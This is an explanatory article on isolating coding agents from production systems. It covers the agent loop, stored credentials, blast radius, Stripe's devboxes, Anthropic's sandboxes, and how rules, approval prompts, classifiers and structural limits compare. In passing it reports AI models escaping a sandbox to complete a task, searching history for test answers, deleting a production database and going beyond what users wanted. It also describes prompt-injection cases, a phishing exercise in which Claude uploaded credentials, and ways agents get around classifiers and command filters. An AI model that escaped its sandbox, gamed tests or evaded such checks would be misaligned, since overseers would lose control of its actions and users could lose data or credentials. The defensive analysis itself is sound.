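# Isolated development environments for coding agents: keeping autonomous agents away from production systems

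## What a coding agent can do on a machine

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading and editing code and running commands until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A coding agent's commands take effect on a real computer, so it can delete files, send data to strangers or change systems that other people rely on. The damage it can do depends largely on where it runs and what it can reach from there.

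An isolated development environment is a workspace that excludes most of what the agent doesn't need. It may be a sandbox, meaning any enforced limit on the files, network and system functions a running program can use, or a devbox, a standardised, replaceable remote machine that holds source code and development services. The main purpose of isolation is to keep the agent away from production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. The reasons are easiest to see when a developer runs an agent without isolation, in a terminal on an ordinary work laptop.

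### One tool call, from proposal to output

A language model only produces text. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that passes the model context, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. They read the source code of eleven such systems and found a version of the same loop in every one. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool, the command line, yet its reported benchmark results fall in the same range as those of far larger systems. The scores are self-reported and come from different models, but they suggest that much of a coding agent's power comes from being able to run shell commands.

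Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows Codex through a small request: add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. With the operating system's part added, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder, and the user's request.
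2. The model replies with a request to use the tool named `shell`, giving the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in.
3. The harness starts that command as a new process on the computer. Depending on its settings, it may ask the user first.
4. The operating system checks whether the process may open the file.
5. The harness adds the command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which either requests another tool call or writes a closing message.

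At step 2, nothing has happened outside the model yet. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model can only propose a tool call, not execute one. It can affect a computer only through a program that acts on its text. The loop runs quickly, though, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

In the check at step 4, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the file's permissions with numbers that identify the user the process belongs to. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another passes on copies of its user and group IDs. The developer's login starts a shell, the shell starts the harness, and the harness starts `cat`, so all of them carry the developer's IDs. (A few special programs, such as `sudo`, can switch to another user's rights, usually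 after a password.) The kernel doesn't record who proposed a command, so it treats a deletion proposed by the model the same as one typed by the developer.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* puts the consequence in five words: the agent can run "any command you could run".

An agent can also affect the machine and reach outside services without using the shell. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run in the harness's own process, and add-on programs that connect the agent to outside services run as separate processes on the host. Like the shell, all of these normally run under the developer's account on a laptop without isolation.

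### What comes with a developer's account

*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) points out that running an agent in an ordinary workstation account exposes every file and session that account can open. The current project is a small part of that, since the home directory also holds other projects, downloads, notes, shell history and the settings of every installed tool. The agent also shares the account's network access, so if the laptop has joined the company's private network, a command the agent runs can usually connect to the same internal servers the developer can.

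Stored credentials matter more than either. A credential is a key, token or password that gives its holder authority over a system, and developers' tools tend to save credentials on disk so that developers don't have to re-enter them. For example, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud can read a key from a file at `~/.aws/credentials` and use it to sign each request. Amazon's servers accept the request because the signature is valid, and they do the same when an agent runs the program, even if the key never appears in the model's prompt.

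Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program has simply because of where it runs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats it as a central risk for agents. A personal blog post, *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026), lists everyday sources of it: Git's credential helpers, SSH agent forwarding (which lends a login key to a remote machine), logged-in cloud tools, Docker's credential store and the configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs services across many servers. In the post, a developer describes keeping a terminal session running on a remote machine and finding that it regained access to his Git credentials each time he reconnected with the editor VS Code. An agent moved to another computer can therefore still have access to a developer's credentials if the developer's tools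 forward them there.

According to *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a University of Cambridge guide for its own engineers, a coding agent usually runs on a machine that stores SSH keys and logins for GitLab and cloud services, and that can reach systems on which production depends. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned in its June 2026 version that even with Claude Code's command sandbox on, commands could still read `~/.aws/credentials` and the SSH folder unless the user blocked access. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most agents also receive each tool's full permissions, such as access to the entire filesystem when they need only a few project files.

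### From a developer's machine to production

Whether any of this endangers customers depends on how closely the laptop is connected to the live system. Software teams usually keep several copies of what they build, and each copy is called an environment. Programmers write and try out code in the development environment, which may be a laptop. It should contain made-up data, and breaking it does little harm. In the quality assurance (QA) environment, testers check that a new version does what it should. Staging is for trying out a release before customers get it, so the team makes it as similar to the live system as is practical. Production is the live system that customers use. The order of QA and staging varies between companies, and small companies often use one environment for both.

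Code moves between these copies by a fixed route. The programmer makes a change on a branch, a separate line of edits, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the shared code. An automated continuous integration (CI) system builds the proposed version and runs the tests. A colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. After the merge, deployment installs the new version on running machines, normally in QA and staging first and in production last. A coding agent can follow the same route, so that its bad changes go through the same tests and review as a person's.

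The automated deployment pipeline is a weak point because it often holds the powerful credentials that deployment needs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes the pipeline as a mechanism that amplifies an agent's privileges, because an agent with modest rights of its own may be able to make the pipeline act with larger ones by editing its configuration file. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that permission to fix a failing test should not include permission to write to the pipeline.

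With a production credential on the laptop, an agent can send commands straight to the cloud provider, bypassing tests and review. An agent used a credential to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS. The harness can't undo such commands. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can reverse a bad edit, but according to its documentation, this covers only files, not changes to remote databases, services or deployments.

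### Where the harm comes from

An agent with this much access may do damage for different reasons, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups into three categories. In it, the company's engineers describe what has worked and what has failed in their own systems. The coding examples here are invented.

- **User misuse.** A developer in a hurry tells the agent to switch off the check that is blocking a release.
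- **Model misbehaviour.** Asked to make a failing test pass, the agent empties the database table that the test complains about.
- **Outside attackers.** A stranger hides a command in a public code library, and the agent runs it while installing the library.

User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when someone asks for a destructive command they don't understand. Better models don't necessarily misbehave less. Anthropic's engineers say that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. The engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

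Outside attackers can use prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. Ordinary software isn't vulnerable to this in the same form. The attack works because the output of every command goes into the prompt (step 5 in the loop above), so the contents of a file arrive in the same stream of text as the user's request. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* explains that a model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in the data. Harnesses label the parts of the prompt by origin, and models learn to give some labels more weight. This helps, but a label is only one more piece of evidence to the model, and clever text can outweigh it.

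Almost anything a coding agent reads can carry a prompt injection. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists project files, source comments, tool output and the files that give an agent new skills. In its opening example, a developer asks for a fix to failing tests in a program's login code. Injected text reaches a helper agent, and if the helper has permission to edit source code, it adds a backdoor that neither the helper nor the developer notices.

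On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that such attacks succeed against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker can adapt and try 100 times. Those are a vendor's figures for its own model. Even if they are accurate, attacks can still succeed, because someone who plants text in a popular repository gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it.

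The instructions can also arrive through the user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested only one prompt, but the result still matters because, from the model's side, the user had asked for this. The case also falls under more than one of Anthropic's headings, since it was an outsider's attack, delivered by an innocent user and carried out by a model that was following instructions.

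### Blast radius

All three causes depend on the same access. Anthropic's engineers split the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They say better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain capabilities and access. This possible damage is usually called the blast radius, meaning everything that could be damaged or disclosed if the agent did the worst its access allows.

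One can write down a blast radius. Suppose a programmer at an online shop starts an agent on her laptop to fix a rounding error in the discount code. The shop and laptop are made up, but the kinds of item in the example are fairly common.

| What the agent can reach | The worst it could do there | Touches production? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's source code | Delete it or insert a backdoor | Not directly: changes must pass CI and review |
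| Nine other private repositories | Copy them to an outsider | No |
| A local test database of invented customers | Erase it | No |
| A key for the staging payment service | Fill staging with false payments | No |
| A connection to the company's private network | Contact the live database server | Yes |
| An SSH key | Log in to the live web servers | Yes |
| A cloud key in `~/.aws/credentials` | Delete the live database and its backups | Yes |
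| A Kubernetes file listing staging and production | Shut down live services | Yes |
| A Git token that can change the deployment pipeline | Make the pipeline install hostile code | Yes |
| Customer records, exported last month to trace a bug | Publish them | Yes: the data is real |

Six of the ten items touch production, and none of the six is related to the discount. Items marked "No" in the last column can still be harmful, since leaking nine private repositories would be serious for most companies. An agent can also combine items. A network route to the live database is of limited use without a password, but an agent that can search the whole home directory may well find one in a forgotten settings file.

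A better model or a more careful user would make the events in the table's middle column less likely, but all of them would remain possible. The repair needs only the source code and the test database. If the machine held nothing else, the worst an agent could do is destroy some of the shop's unfinished work and a set of invented customer records, provided that somebody still read the code before merging it. In its guide, the University of Cambridge asks its engineers to do this even when the agent is isolated.

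## How a devbox works, from creation to disposal

In the discount-code example, an agent on the programmer's laptop could reach ten things, but the repair needed only two. Removing the other eight from the laptop is hard because the programmer needs most of them for other work. A devbox starts as an empty machine. The company adds what the development work needs and can hand out a fresh copy for every task.

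The payments company Stripe runs its coding agents, which it calls minions, on devboxes. Stripe engineer Alistair Gray described the system in the two-part *Minions* in February 2026.

Stripe built devboxes for human developers, years before coding agents existed. In Made of Bugs' *Stripe's monorepo developer environment*, a former employee who worked there from 2012 to 2019 describes the early version from memory. Some engineers at the time ran unfinished code on their own laptops, so each laptop needed every program that Stripe's code depended on. If one team added a dependency on Redis, a fast data store, everyone else needed Redis too, and engineers shared the setup commands by word of mouth. Stripe then settled on giving each developer a cloud machine outside production. The team that added Redis could install it on all of those machines by changing one shared configuration.

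### Preparing machines in advance

A Stripe devbox is an EC2 instance, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that Stripe rents in Amazon's data centres. It contains Stripe's source code and runs the services an engineer or agent is working on.

Setting up such a machine from nothing is a lot of work, since Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code in a few large repositories. Stripe therefore keeps a warm pool, a stock of machines that it has started and prepared before anyone asks for them. In the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, Gray lists some of the preparation:

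- copying the repositories onto the machine
- filling the caches of the build tool and the type checker, so that the first build doesn't have to redo work whose results are already known
- starting the services that generate code in the background

Stripe aims to have a devbox ready within 10 seconds of a request. It comes with a recent copy of the main code, and its user can immediately run a test or start a web service.

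The speed matters for isolation as well as convenience. When a new machine takes 10 seconds, engineers have little reason to reuse an old one that still holds whatever earlier tasks left on it. Gray writes that many engineers use one devbox per task and may have half a dozen running at a time.

### One run, from a chat message to a merged change

A run usually begins in Slack, a workplace chat program. An engineer tags the minion app in a thread about a change, and the agent receives the whole thread, including any links. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) describes a demonstration by the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski, who wrote a message asking for a better code example on a product page, then added an emoji reaction that selected the repository and started the run. The model received the instruction "Implement this task completely", followed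 by his message. Engineers can also start minions from other internal programs. When CI detects a flaky test, one that passes and fails unpredictably, it opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test.

Before the model does anything, ordinary code fetches the content of links that look relevant. This saves the agent some searching, but it also puts text from those pages into the prompt from the start, so whoever wrote them could include a prompt injection.

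The agent then works on its devbox, reading and editing files and running commands in the loop described earlier. Its harness, a modified version of Block's open-source coding agent goose, alternates between periods when the model decides what to do and fixed steps that always run. The agent can also search internal documentation and code through a shared set of tools.

When the agent finishes its edits, the harness runs linters, programs that check code for style errors and common mistakes. Stripe's local checks take less than five seconds. The harness repeats them until the code has a fair chance of passing CI, because an error that takes seconds to find on the devbox would take a full test run to find in CI.

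The harness then pushes the branch, copying it from the devbox to the shared code host. CI selects and runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If a failing test comes with an automatic repair, Stripe's system applies it. If other failures remain, the agent gets one chance to fix them and the harness pushes again. After this second CI run, the branch goes back to the engineer whether or not the tests pass.

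Gray says the limit is two rounds because each round takes computing time and model usage, and further rounds bring less and less improvement. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a software vendor's survey of the public record, links the limit to the load on Stripe's test system. A different Stripe team has said that running every test on every change had become unsustainable, partly because engineers have made changes faster since adopting AI.

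The engineer who asked for the work reads the result. If it looks right, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it. Otherwise the engineer can send the minion further instructions or finish the work by hand. Minions don't merge their own changes, which according to Vo go through the same review as a person's. If a bad change still gets through, Stripe can use its deployment system to return to the previous version.

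Gray doesn't say when Stripe destroys a minion's machine. It is unlikely to happen at the first push, since the engineer may want to continue from there. After the merge, nobody needs the machine, because the code is on the code host and engineers can look up the agent's decisions and actions on a web page after the run ends. In the older system described by Made of Bugs, a single command destroyed a devbox and replaced it, usually from a stock of warm spares.

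### How much work goes through the system

When the first part of Gray's account appeared on 9 February 2026, Stripe was merging over 1,000 minion-written pull requests a week. Ten days later he put the figure at over 1,300. People reviewed all of these changes but wrote none of the code. The most recent figure, from the organisers' summary of a talk recorded in May 2026 (Gray, 2026, *Stripe Minions*), is only "thousands" of agent-written pull requests a week.

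Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* in April 2026 that the company had merged an average of well over a thousand production pull requests a day in the previous year. At 1,000 a day, 1,300 a week would be about a fifth of the total, or a quarter if the average covers only working days. The share in February was probably lower, because Collison's figure was "well over" a thousand.

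The number of merged changes also doesn't measure their difficulty. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) reports that minions do best on well-defined tasks, such as changing a configuration, upgrading a software library or tidying a small piece of code.

Volumes like these strain human review, which Kaliski expects to become the scarce resource as code gets easier to produce. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes how one programmer at the company Imprint merged 170 pull requests in seven days, roughly one per hour. An internal cloud system called `fleet` produced 153 of them. The other 17, which needed more nuance or concerned the user interface, came from a harness on the programmer's laptop. About 150 of the 170 went to production through automatic deployment. Even if a devbox confines the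 agent well, someone still has to judge the code it writes, and at that rate there isn't much time for each change.

### What the machine lacks

Stripe's devboxes run in its QA environment. Gray writes that minions therefore have no access to real user data, production services or "arbitrary network egress" (egress is traffic leaving the agent's environment).

The agent uses test data instead of customers' records, and copies of Stripe's services on the devbox instead of the live ones. If it empties a table or crashes a service, no customer notices.

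If the shop programmer's agent moved to this kind of devbox, it would lose two of the six items that touched production, the exported customer records and the connection to the live database server. The SSH key and the Kubernetes file would be of little use even if somebody copied them over by mistake, because the devbox would have no route to the servers they open. The cloud key works through Amazon's public service, so its risk would depend on whether the network rules let the agent contact that service. The Git token would remain a risk, because the agent needs permission to deliver its branch, and if that permission also covers the deployment pipeline, the agent still has a way into production.

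In Part 1 of Gray's account, Stripe calls the devboxes "isolated from production resources and the internet". The phrase in Part 2, no "arbitrary network egress", is more exact. Without any network connection, a minion couldn't complete one pass through its loop, because the harness has to send the prompt to a model that runs elsewhere. It also couldn't push a branch or look up a ticket. Some of the tools available to minions connect to outside companies' online services.

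Part 1 could still be right in a narrow sense if every connection from a devbox ends at a Stripe server that forwards approved requests. Even then, information would leave the company, but only by routes Stripe had chosen. The word "arbitrary" matters because the agent can't send the source code to an address it found in a malicious file, but it can still send text to every destination on Stripe's list. Gray doesn't publish the list or explain how Stripe enforces it.

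### Full permissions without confirmation

Minions work unattended, so nobody is there to approve a risky command. People who see approval prompts all day also tend to accept them without reading. Gray argues that an agent can safely run with full permissions and skip the confirmation prompts because its mistakes are "confined to the limited blast radius of one devbox".

If an agent empties a database table on a devbox, the damage can be fixed by creating a new machine. This doesn't depend on the model being careful, so it works just as well if the agent has misunderstood the task or is following a stranger's instructions.

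The devbox doesn't contain the effects of everything an agent does. Code leaves the devbox when the harness pushes the branch, and if a backdoor gets past the tests and the reviewers, it ends up in production. Calls to internal tools also take effect outside the devbox, and Stripe has separate controls to stop minions from doing anything destructive with those tools.

The limit of *one* devbox also depends on whether the machines can reach each other. In the system Made of Bugs describes, every engineer could log in to every devbox over SSH, which made it easier to help a colleague. An agent with an engineer's key could have reached other people's machines too. Gray doesn't say whether one minion's devbox can now connect to another.

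All of this is Stripe's description of its own system. Gray reports no test of the isolation, such as a security team trying to reach production from a devbox. The outside accounts rely on Stripe's posts and employees, so they don't provide independent evidence. Port treats an engineering manager's statement to the press as independent confirmation of the weekly figures, but the manager works at Stripe.

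The design is plausible, and Stripe has kept its devboxes outside production for years. But for most of that time, the boundary only had to prevent accidents by well-meaning employees. That record is weak evidence that it would stop an agent that searches for a way around it, as Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models do.

### One machine per task

Giving each task its own machine prevents agents from interfering with each other. Suppose two agents share a folder, and one renames a function while the other is running its tests. The tests fail, and the second agent spends time on a fault it didn't cause. Developers can avoid this on a laptop with Git worktrees, which are separate working folders for the same repository, but worktrees separate only the files. Both agents may still use the same local database, and two copies of a web service can't both listen on the same network port.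 The agents also compete for processor and memory, and Vo remarks that three or four of them can make a high-end laptop's fans very loud.

A fresh machine also has a known starting state. If the tests passed on the main code and fail after the agent's edits, the edits are the likely cause. On a machine that has been in use for months, the cause might equally be an old library or a forgotten change to a setting. Engineers call this gradual divergence from the starting state "drift". According to Made of Bugs, Stripe's standard advice for a faulty devbox was once to fetch the latest code and create a new machine, which solved most problems. Gray describes such machines with a phrase common among system administrators, "cattle, not pets", meaning that one replaces them instead of repairing them.

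The most important security benefit of destroying the machine is that nothing stays behind for the next task. An agent that follows a prompt injection might add a line to the shell's startup file. On a long-lived machine, that line would run again in every later task, including tasks unrelated to the injection. Long-lived machines also collect credentials from one-off logins, so the blast radius grows without anyone deciding to enlarge it.

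Disposing of a devbox removes the effects of a bad run only if the replacement is clean. If agents could write to the caches or the machine image from which Stripe prepares new devboxes, one compromised run could affect many later ones. Disposing of a devbox also doesn't undo anything that has already left the machine, such as a pushed branch or a message sent through a tool.

A company that wants disposable machines has to keep everything of lasting value somewhere else. Before 2019, Stripe's engineers kept their source code on their laptops, and a program copied each edit to the devbox, partly so that they could destroy the devbox without losing work. Today most of them edit code directly on the devbox through a remote connection, and minions also make their edits there, so the only copy of new work may be on the devbox until the first push.

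### Remote environments from other companies

Few companies have a team that can build what Stripe built, but some AI companies now offer remote machines as part of their products. Anthropic released one such product, Claude Code on the web, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), each session runs in its own isolated cloud sandbox, where the agent has full access to its server. As with Stripe's devboxes, the agent can act freely inside the sandbox, and the limits apply at its boundary.

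Anthropic is more specific than Stripe about credentials. The sandbox never contains the user's Git credentials or signing keys. When the agent pushes code, the request goes to a service outside the sandbox, which checks, for example, that the push is going to the branch set for that session. If the checks pass, the service adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. A compromised agent could still put hostile code on the branch it is allowed to change, and the user might merge it, so Anthropic somewhat overstates the protection when it concludes that the user is safe from further harm even if code in the sandbox is compromised.

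The two systems also differ in what the machine comes with. Stripe's devboxes include the company's own services and test data. Anthropic can't prepare this for every customer, so a customer whose tests need an internal database has to provide a substitute or skip those tests. Connecting the agent to the real database would be easier, but it would undo much of the isolation.

Start-ups sell similar machines that work with agents from several companies. *Stripe Founders Back Hoplite's $5.5M Bet* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such start-up, Hoplite, whose investors include Stripe's founders, John and Patrick Collison, who invested personally. Developers connect a GitHub repository, and each agent gets an isolated workspace in the cloud. Hoplite's main selling point is convenience, since developers can run many agents at once without keeping a laptop on. They can also bring their existing settings,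 which saves time but may carry credentials into the new workspace.

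## Structural limits compared with rules, prompts and classifiers

A company can limit an agent by moving it to a separate machine, giving it written rules, having a person approve its commands, or having a second model check them. Any of these might stop the agent from deleting the online shop's live database. A useful way to compare them is by what has to work for each limit to hold.

| Control | Example at the online shop | What has to work |
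|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The project's instruction file contains the line "Never touch the live database" | The model must take the line into account and follow it |
| Human approval | The harness asks the programmer before each command | She must read the command and understand its effects |
| Classifier | A second model checks each command before it runs | It must recognise the danger and notice that nobody asked for it |
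| Command rule in the harness | The harness refuses commands that start with `aws rds delete` | The dangerous command must match the pattern |
| Permission enforced by the operating system or a remote service | Amazon's servers refuse deletions requested with the agent's key | Somebody must have set the permission correctly, and the check must work |
| No route or credential | The devbox has no key for the database and no connection to it | Nobody must have left another way in |

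Instructions, approvals and classifiers are policy-based restrictions, which depend on a model or a person judging each action correctly. Missing network routes, withheld credentials and permissions enforced outside the harness are structural containment, because they limit what the agent can reach whatever it decides to do. Command rules fall in between, because the harness applies them without judgement but only to commands it can recognise.

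Winninger (2026) writes in *Steerability via constraints* that prompts are advisory, since the model may not follow them, while virtual machines and filtered network traffic enforce isolation "that no prompt-level instruction can grant or revoke".

### Where the line blurs

An allowlist, which permits listed destinations or actions and refuses everything else, can combine a rule with a structural limit. Deciding what goes on the list is a matter of policy. The limit is structural if a program outside the sandbox enforces that policy by refusing every other connection. The agent can't persuade the program to make an exception, but a careless list will still let data out. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* calls the policy the access control specification and the part that enforces it the reference monitor.

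*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that turns written policy into structural limits. An agent translates a project's rules into a small formal language, and the system compiles the result into checks in the operating system's kernel. One check kills any `git commit` command unless the tests have passed. The kernel applies this check the same way every time, but a model still has to translate the rules correctly.

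A structural limit can also depend on judgement if it allows exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic notes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception.

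### Ideas from the 1970s

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when many people shared one large machine and couldn't trust each other's programs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem and defined confinement as running a program so that it can't transmit information to any other program except its caller. A developer wants something close to this from a sandboxed coding agent, which should return its work to the developer and send nothing to anyone else.

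A year earlier, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, had set out the idea of the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. Programs must not be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

These three requirements set a stricter test than the question in the table. A written instruction fails all three, because the model it is meant to restrain also interprets it. A classifier runs separately from the agent, but nobody can verify a large language model by inspecting it, and Claude Code does not send some kinds of action to its classifier. The Linux kernel is harder to tamper with or bypass, but it is far too large for anyone to verify completely.

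*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected design principles that engineers still use. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it, so that a forgotten rule causes an error message instead of a leak. A devbox follows both principles if the company starts with an empty machine and adds only what the task needs.

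Their principle of psychological acceptability concerns users, who will work around a protection mechanism that is too inconvenient, according to *Protection of Information*, a short summary of the paper.

### Written instructions

Teams often put security rules in a file that the agent reads when it starts, called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many other agents. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, used a language model to pick out the security rules, and compared them with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be.

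A permission setting can enforce the rule "Never run `npm publish`", which bans the command that releases a software package, but no setting can enforce a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because that would require recognising a secret. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file, and the developer gets no sign that Claude Code could enforce only the first.

Yan's method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that a person read in full, so the percentages apply only to the kind of rule it could find. They also count only Claude Code's own controls, including its sandbox, and leave out controls that a team sets up outside Claude Code, such as a devbox that holds no customer secrets for the agent to write to a log.

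*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file alongside an enforced limit. Three coding agents, with their permission prompts off, worked on small repositories that contained temptations, such as an old route to a service marked "do not use", or a powerful access token next to an expired one. In some runs, a filter called the gate blocked forbidden requests from the agent to a mock service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate stopped them every time. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

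Of the five blocked attempts, three came without the rules file and two with it, too few to show whether the file helped. Dhuri had meant to test the file without the gate as well, but a script error left the gate on in most of those runs. The file may have had some influence. In all five runs without it, the agent OpenCode used a token it had found, but it tried to do so only once in the five runs with the file.

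The file also made one agent perform worse. One line required protection against duplicate requests, and another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. While three other agents followed the second line, Codex followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. An instruction can therefore cause failures even when the agent is trying to follow it.

### Approval prompts

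Claude Code originally asked the user before editing a file or running most commands. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

The same post reports better evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a loss of attention called approval fatigue.

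The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and this might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was comparing the testers with its own classifier.

Claude Code's users have also behaved as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle predicts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

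A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, since commands that stay within its file and network limits don't need approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Still, if people's attention declines as quickly as the testers' did, they may judge prompts better when there are fewer of them.

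NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using human approval as an occasional fallback for actions the sandbox would otherwise block. It advises against saving approvals for reuse, because an attacker could exploit them later, and against letting users override a company's ban on access to its most sensitive files.

### Classifiers

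Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an action goes through it:

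1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user.

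The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. So the agent can't use its explanations to influence the classifier's decision, and a prompt injection in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly.

In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only about nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history.

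More recent results vary widely. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of these at first and 7% after improvements.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs and restart services. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. Some of these actions never went to the classifier, which missed 70% of those that did. Another language model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even so, the miss rate clearly depends on the kind of action.

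Even a classifier with a fairly low miss rate will probably let a risky action through if an agent attempts enough of them. Suppose an agent attempts ten, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The probability that the classifier blocks all ten is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, so at least one gets through about 84% of the time. With a 7% miss rate, at least one still gets through about 52% of the time.

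The errors may not be independent, though. If the classifier wrongly treats "clean up the PR" as consent to one action, it may well make the same mistake with the next nine. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one action gets through falls to 17%, but all ten then get through together. An agent can also push that chance above 84% by rewording a blocked command until some version passes.

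Two different checks can also share weaknesses. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of these, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a person to the classifier therefore helped less than multiplying the two miss rates would predict, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both.

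### Limits that don't depend on judgement

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude uploaded cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs because an employee had pasted in an attacker's prompt. Anthropic argues that no classifier could have detected anything unusual, since the request came from the user, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Two structural limits could have prevented this regardless of who made the request. A network rule could have blocked the upload, and a file limit could have kept Claude out of the credentials folder.

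Anthropic's argument is a little too pessimistic about classifiers. Auto mode, which came out after the exercise, now has a category of actions it should never approve, even if the user asks for them, including sending secrets to an outside address. But the classifier still has to recognise the secret, which might be difficult when the attacker's prompt tells the agent to encode it first.

Command rules in the harness don't need judgement either, but an agent can easily get around them. NVIDIA explains that the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't control the programs that the command then runs. If a rule blocks the deletion command `rm`, the agent can write a Python script that deletes the same files. Limits in the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

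Structural limits also make some work harder. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 89 command-line tasks to 12 coding agents, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy enforced by Linux. The policy allowed only a fixed list of network destinations, made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, success rates fell for all 12 agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

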